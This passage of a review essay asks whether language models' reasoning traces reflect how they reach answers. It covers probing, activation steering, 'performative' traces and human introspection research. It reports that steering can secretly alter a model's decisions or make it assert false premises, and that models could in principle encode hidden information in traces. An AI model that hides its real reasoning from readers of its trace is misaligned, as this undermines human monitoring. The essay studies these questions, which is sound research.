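Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence after which the answer no longer changes. They forced an answer after every sentence in traces from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

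$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards. This is evidence of a real boundary, which the definition alone can't provide because every trace has a largest increase. The model usually moved most of the way from no clear answer to its final one in a single sentence.

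The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma typically reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the test, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The reasoning before the boundary was often a real search. In many traces, GPT-OSS-20B would have given a different answer with high confidence before it reached the final one. On MATH-500, traces with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without.

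The researchers tested whether the later text mattered by changing some numbers by up to five in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME 2025 problems. In one version, they changed numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after the boundary |
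|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This comparison tends to make the later text look unimportant, because the model can still read all the essential working, unchanged, in the second version. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. Text after the boundary can therefore influence the answer, although it usually just confirms it.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the problem, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. However, they excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace. That removes most of the easy recall questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the largest gap, so the two studies compare different ranges of difficulty.

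### Decisions that probes can read before the trace

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning began. They tested five small models without reasoning training on four kinds of question with two possible answers, and told the models to think step by step. The table gives averages over the five models.

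| Task | Gain in accuracy from written reasoning | AUROC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement about history contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

Answers were hardest to predict in advance on the logic task, where reasoning helped most, so models seem to work out more of the answer to that task while writing. But a larger gain from reasoning did not always mean less predictable answers. On the same task, Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning than any other model (24.2 points), yet its answers were the easiest to predict.

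Cox and colleagues then changed the activations, a technique called steering. They subtracted the average activations before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference to the activations at each later token:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})$$

Changes in this direction altered the models' answers more often than changes of equal size in other directions. In one case, a model had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi, but after the change it began its reasoning with the false statement that Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite answer. In other cases, the models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow.

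Similarly, whether a reasoning model will use a tool, such as a weather service, can often be predicted before it starts reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests, some of which called for one of the listed tools. Before the first token of the trace, a simple probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

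At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and which way the researchers pushed the decision. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model reasoned that it could not play music. The steered model identified the same problem but concluded that the user might want the volume changed, and set it to 100. Someone who read only this trace would see a poor argument but no sign of interference. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

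Neither result proves that the model had made its decision before it began to write. In both studies, the researchers kept altering the activations throughout the trace, so the decisions may have changed because of the continued intervention rather than the model's initial state. The tool study's main results also lack a comparison with a classifier that sees only the request and the list of tools. Such a classifier may be able to predict the decision when no listed tool fits the request.

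### A decision that appears only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026) did make that comparison in *Why2Speak* and found the opposite. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a conversation among several people and had to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the trace, their probe's AUROC was 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 they got from the text alone. At the end of the trace, it was 0.976.

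The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because by then the trace usually contains an argument for speaking or staying silent, and the probe may be detecting that argument. The low score before the trace matters more. At that point, a probe could identify fairly well what kind of contribution the conversation lacked, such as a correction or a definition, but not whether the model would speak.

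Mendi and Bent also checked whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the trace short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with meaningless filler changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. After they accounted for this, the first half of the real reasoning still moved decisions modestly but reliably towards the model's original choice.

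### What explains the different results?

Most of these findings fit the explanation that a probe can read an answer early if the model can work it out, or nearly work it out, while processing the question. A recall question may need only one stored fact, and recognizing that no available tool can play a requested song is not much harder. Larger models store more facts and have more layers, so they can do more before they write anything. Models need the trace for problems that take many successive steps, for the reasons given in the section on training.

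The conversation task supports this explanation. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so it needed a trace to decide usefully. Mendi and Bent then trained a copy to decide immediately. That copy made better decisions than the original with a trace, and a probe could read its decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The task was the same, so the type of decision cannot fully explain when a model settles on its answer, and training can make a model decide at once where it previously decided while writing.

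### Is the remaining text a performance?

Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative if the model keeps writing what looks like step-by-step reasoning without disclosing that it is already confident of its answer. Despite the name, their experiments don't imply that the model is writing for an audience. The later text could be a check, as when a person adds up a restaurant bill a second time and usually gets the same total. It works as a check only if it can still change the answer.

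Later reasoning can sometimes change an answer that a probe has already predicted. In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe became 90% confident of an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At the 38th step, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. In Cox and colleagues' study, a probe could predict the models' answers about anachronisms almost perfectly in advance, but when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

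The car wash question provides another small piece of evidence. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, put it to Qwen3-8B 210 times, half of them with thinking mode on. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving only ten times, nine of them in thinking mode. Jo then asked an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, what Qwen3-8B was about to recommend. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for ten of 16 runs that ended with "walk", and also for five of six that ended with "drive". On unrelated text it answered "walk" only 17% of the time.

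This fits the idea that the model initially favored walking and that its reasoning occasionally changed the answer at a late stage. Six runs of one question are very little evidence, though, and the oracle's answers depended on Jo's wording. Even when the oracle's input included the words of the recommendation, it identified "walk" in only two of 16 runs when Jo asked an open question, compared with 11 when the question named both options.

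Another difficulty is that a probe may detect the next word instead of the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and trained two probes on the same positions, just before the written reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 96.6% of the time. The other identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A probe did no better than chance at identifying the final answer sixteen tokens before the conclusion named it, but was right 86% of the time one token before.

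Those runs had thinking mode off. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU questions, with a probe that could use the whole trace so far. The probe could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. This test is much closer to the set-up of *Reasoning Theater*, so their objection does not overturn that paper's main result. The objection still makes a sudden rise in a probe's accuracy late in a trace hard to interpret.

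Forcing models to answer partway through their traces also suggests that many settle late. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models tested, the probability of the final answer kept rising as the model was given more of the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes calculations in which a probe could read information about carried digits from the prompt onwards, but the model's own top answer usually became and stayed correct only near the end of the trace.

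"Performative" is therefore a fair description of some traces, such as one in which R1 went through all four options for a history question three times while the probe's confidence hardly changed, but it is too strong for the rest. Scalena and colleagues caution that text after the boundary may have functions that forced answers do not measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for a follow-up question. Boppana and colleagues themselves explain the extra text without assuming pretence. They point out that rewards for right answers give a model little reason to be brief or to state its conclusion early, as a cooperative speaker in Grice's sense would.

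### Does the reasoning happen in the text at all?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default study a model's internal states, not its written reasoning. This position paper compares three hypotheses about what mainly carries the reasoning:

- Internal states: the activations carry the intermediate results, and the text reports them only partly. The evidence includes probes that predict answers early and interventions on activations that improve reasoning without any written steps.
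- Written text: the visible steps themselves do the work. The best evidence comes from systems that force the answer to depend on the text, for example by passing the written steps to a program that computes the result.
- Extra computation: what helps is having more passes or more attempts, whatever form they take. Support comes from voting among many attempts, and from the experiments in which rows of dots replaced reasoning steps.

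Many experiments cannot distinguish these hypotheses because they change several things at once. Lengthening a trace, for instance, adds words and computation and also changes the activations. Wang proposes changing each factor separately, with a control that uses the same amount of computation, and deciding in advance which results would support each hypothesis.

Wang then used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B to compare methods that steer a model's internal activations with methods that use extra computation, such as repeated attempts and automatic checks.

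| Kind of task | Test | Most accurate method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word problems | GSM8K-Platinum | Internal states | 1.9 points |
| Answer depends on a written search plan | HotpotQA | Written text | 2.3 points |
| Many possible solutions to search through | MATH-500 | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Writing code that must run | HumanEval+ | No consistent winner | 0.6 points |

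On the word problems, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant internal state did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting the internal state while preserving the text, but on HotpotQA it did 1.9 points more. Wang therefore defends internal states only as the best default assumption for ordinary tasks, and says which results would count against that assumption.

The paper's title overstates these results. The winning methods led by only two or three points and used at most about 2.25 times as much computation as an immediate answer. Written reasoning had no room to grow into the long traces that reasoning models rely on. Improving answers by steering activations also shows only that those activations can affect reasoning, not that the unaltered model reasons mainly through them.

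*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that activations contain something missing from the text. The researchers translated activations from different layers into associated words and followed how these changed during a trace. For Qwen3, a classifier using this information distinguished faithful traces from unfaithful ones with an average accuracy of about 75%, compared with 58% for a language model that judged only the text and 50% for guessing.

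Text and internal states also shape each other, so they are not really competing explanations. The activations produce each token, which then affects the activations in every later pass. Scalena and colleagues came close to the test that Wang asks for when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary. This left the amount of text almost the same but changed 39% of the answers. On those contest problems, the content of the text affected the answers, which neither extra computation nor internal states that develop independently of the text can explain.

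## Are people's accounts of their own reasoning any more accurate?

People's explanations of their own choices are often wrong too, especially when someone asks for the reason afterwards. People are more accurate when they describe their steps while still working on a problem.

### Reasons for choosing identical stockings

The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

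Some of these people may have been partly right. If the last pair felt softer because it came last, someone who said "it felt softer" correctly reported what they had noticed but didn't know why it felt that way. Their explanation was incomplete rather than false, like a model's trace that includes its actual reasoning but omits the hint.

Another of their experiments is closer to the hint test for models. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and offered explanations such as "My mother uses Tide" instead. About half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson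 therefore calculated

$$\text{awareness ratio}=\frac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{cued students who gave the answer}-\text{uncued students who gave it}}$$

If 20 of 100 students given the cue say "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 not given it, the cue influenced about ten students. If five students report an influence, the ratio of reported to actual influence is 50%. The real ratios for the eight expected answers ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some answers more students reported an influence than were influenced. The hint test counts only answers that changed, so it cannot detect when a model credits a hint that made no difference.

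Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of what happened in their minds. Their explanations are right when the real cause is also a plausible one. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted nearly the same effect, so those who read the description seemed to know no more about their own reactions than an outsider could guess.

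These experiments cannot show how often everyday explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's related studies, using more suitable statistics, found that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements.

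### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment shows that a group's explanations miss something, but it can't identify which person's explanation is wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

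Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including what they said in interviews afterwards, the figure was still no more than 26%. They did not notice more swaps when the pairs looked less alike. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Some explanations could not have been true, as when people who had chosen a blonde praised the woman's dark hair. Others fitted the original choice better than the photograph they were holding, as when people praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. So people invented some of their reasons but remembered others from the original choice.

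The Psychologist reports that Johansson interviewed the participants and ruled out the possibility that they had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. In a later study by the same group, people tasted jams and smelled teas, and again noticed no more than a third of the swaps. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Still, choosing between two strangers' faces involves few steps that anyone could remember, so the results are better evidence of how people explain preferences than of how they explain a calculation.

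### When thinking aloud is reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered Nisbett and Wilson by asking when people's reports can be trusted. They proposed that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. A report is most reliable under these conditions:

- The person attended to the information at the time.
- The person speaks during the task, or immediately afterwards.
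- The instruction is to say what comes to mind, without selecting, explaining or justifying it.
- A question asked afterwards concerns one particular attempt, not how the person usually works.

Thinking aloud should also leave the thinking largely unchanged, given the right instructions. Someone who says "carry the one" while adding is only voicing what they already have in mind. But someone asked to give a reason for each step must work out something they would not otherwise have considered, which can change how they solve the problem.

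This explains the stocking result, since the shoppers had probably never thought about position and had to guess when asked why. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats the two pairs of researchers as typical of opposing positions on introspection, but much of their evidence is compatible. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people who explain their motives afterwards are no more accurate than observers. Their theory supports trusting the running commentary of someone solving an equation, but not most answers to "why did you take that job?"

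Even thinking aloud misses steps that have become automatic and ideas that arrive all at once. In an older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. A psychology professor instead described an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

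Ericsson and Simon did not take reports at face value. If someone merely agrees that they divided a problem into smaller goals, that is weak evidence, because they could agree without remembering anything. It is much stronger evidence if they name specific goals that fit the rest of their behaviour. The same standard is useful for models. The phrase "let me double-check" is weak evidence that a model checked its work, and a recalculated number that later steps use is better evidence.

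### Reasoning without language

A running commentary would also be incomplete if some reasoning does not use words. Brain scans can identify a person's language network, a set of areas in the left hemisphere that respond more to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that this network does not respond when people do mathematics or work out what someone else is thinking. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still do both. For example, they can see that if 123 goes with 321, then 456 should go with 654 (The New York Times, 2024).

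Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended this to logic. In one task, people had to discover a rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. In another, they judged arguments in the form of modus ponens or the harder modus tollens. The language network responded little or no more strongly to finding a rule than to applying a known one, or to the harder arguments than to the easier ones. Two people with severe aphasia, who did no better than chance on understanding sentences, scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of visual patterns.

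The scans alone do not show that logic needs no language, because people had to read both the easy and the hard arguments. The aphasia results are better evidence, but they come from two people who lost their language in their forties, so they cannot show whether language helped those people learn to reason. Kean and colleagues leave that question open. Other researchers point out that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on reasoning tests, and that keeping people's verbal abilities busy can interfere with other tasks. Kean and colleagues think both findings have simpler explanations.

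This is evidence against the blogger Goedecke's defense of models' reasoning, though it doesn't show that people never reason in words. He argues that reasoning probably requires language, since it involves choosing between options and noticing wrong turns. Andrea Gregor de Varda, who led the study of effort in people and models, suspects that models don't use language to think either. He told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably takes place in an abstract form.

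### Where a trace differs from a report

A model's trace resembles some human reports more than others:

| | Explaining afterwards | Thinking aloud | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it appears | After the choice | During the task | Before the answer |
| Where it comes from | Memory and guesses about likely causes | Whatever the person is attending to | The network that also writes the answer |
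| Effect on the answer | None, unless the person reconsiders | Usually small | Possibly large, because later passes read it |
| What it tends to omit | Causes the person did not notice | Automatic steps | Some hints, and the work within each pass |

People's and models' accounts of their reasoning are most alike in what they leave out. Both can give a convincing reason and omit the factor that decided the outcome. Both can also draw on ready-made reasons, since people know what usually makes someone choose a pair of stockings, and a model has learned from human text what an explanation usually sounds like.

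The likeness fails when the model uses the trace to reach its answer. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. Someone multiplying on paper also relies on what they have written, but they remember the problem and the plan, whereas the person in the room has only what is on the board.

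Notes of this kind can be essential without explaining much. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each comes from the earlier ones:

$$42=1\times14+1\times5+2\times2+5\times1+14\times1$$

A program needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth, but the list does not show the multiplications. The program could also add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads them back. The list would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would work just as well, but anyone who read the list literally would be misled. Models could in principle use such codes, but this example does not show that they commonly do. When Lanham and colleagues reworded a model's reasoning, the model's accuracy barely changed.

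The whiteboard comparison also understates how much a model retains between passes. Later passes can use the activations from earlier positions, which the software usually stores. Levy and colleagues point out that the network could recompute everything in these activations from the text. But a human reader cannot, and so cannot see much of what the next pass can use.

If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, its reply is much more like the shoppers' explanations, because the reply comes after the answer. Many users never see the original trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of it, which add another step between the reader and the computation.

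### Should a trace be called thought?

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argue in *Position*, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" traces. They say a trace may have a readable meaning, but nothing guarantees it. In their maze experiments, networks trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than networks trained on either kind alone. They suggest that it may matter more for traces to be consistent than correct. But swapped traces did harm in the later experiments with artificial mathematics, so this does not hold for every task.

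They also dismiss the "aha" in DeepSeek's famous trace because the next pass differs by only one extra token. That goes too far, since the activations just before the word could already reflect a contradiction in the text. A probe's confidence was also more likely to shift in traces that contained phrases like it.

They worry that traces create false trust. In one experiment, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones after seeing a trace or a summary of one. This is a good reason to be careful about showing traces to users. But the experiment varied what people saw and not what the text was called, so it does not show that renaming traces would reduce false trust.

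*Position* suggests thinking of a trace as text that the model adds to its own prompt. If $T$ is the task and $A$ the added text, $A$ is useful when

$$P(\text{solve }T\mid T+A)>P(\text{solve }T\mid T)$$

Such text does not have to make sense to a person. But correct working also satisfies the inequality, so this description does not settle whether the meaning of the words matters.

Some traces can reasonably be called "reasoning" because they carry results the model's answer depends on. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that certain tokens store intermediate values, and that changing them can change the final answer, much as changing a variable changes what a program returns. If reasoning means reaching a conclusion through linked steps, such a trace is part of the reasoning. However, removing the tokens that did not hold results did not affect performance.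 The evidence therefore supports counting the stored values, but not all of the surrounding prose, as part of the computation.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues against using the word "reasoning" for language models at all, because standard definitions of it do not fit what a transformer computes and the term carries associations from philosophy and psychology.

In July 2026, the journalist John Pavlus asked researchers on both sides about the dispute for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Kambhampati compared a trace to mumbling words to jog one's memory, and suggested that models mostly retrieve something close to what they saw in training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said of a recent mathematical proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could read its chain of thought. The text OpenAI had released was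 a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

Pavlus recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND". He advised calling it "G0034" instead and then trying to show that it understood anything. Pavlus decides to treat "reasoning" like "horsepower", a convenient word that does not imply that an engine contains a horse.

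Several parts of this dispute are factual. One is whether the content of a trace affects the answer on a given task. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of trace: its own, a correct one, a slightly corrupted one and an irrelevant one of the same length. Another is whether models have learned general methods or retrieve similar examples, which researchers can test on problems unlike those in training. Bubeck also told Quanta Magazine that the failures Apple found came from a quirk of training that models since GPT-5.5 do not share. Outsiders can test those models on the same puzzles, but they cannot examine how the models solve them without the original traces.

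Psychologists who use models' reasoning traces as evidence about human thought may also draw false conclusions. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that the tokens in a trace may reflect habits of style or formatting instead of the underlying computation. Calling the tokens "thoughts" makes this easier to overlook, but avoiding the word would not make a measurement based on them valid.

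Experiments cannot settle some other disagreements. If changing one number in a trace changed the answer, and the same trace omitted a hint that influenced the model, Kambhampati and Bubeck could accept both findings and still disagree about whether the text is "thought", because they may define the word differently. But reasoning cannot require an accurate account in words, since people with severe aphasia can solve problems they cannot describe. A fluent account is also not enough to show that reasoning took place, because people have confidently given reasons for choosing faces they had rejected.
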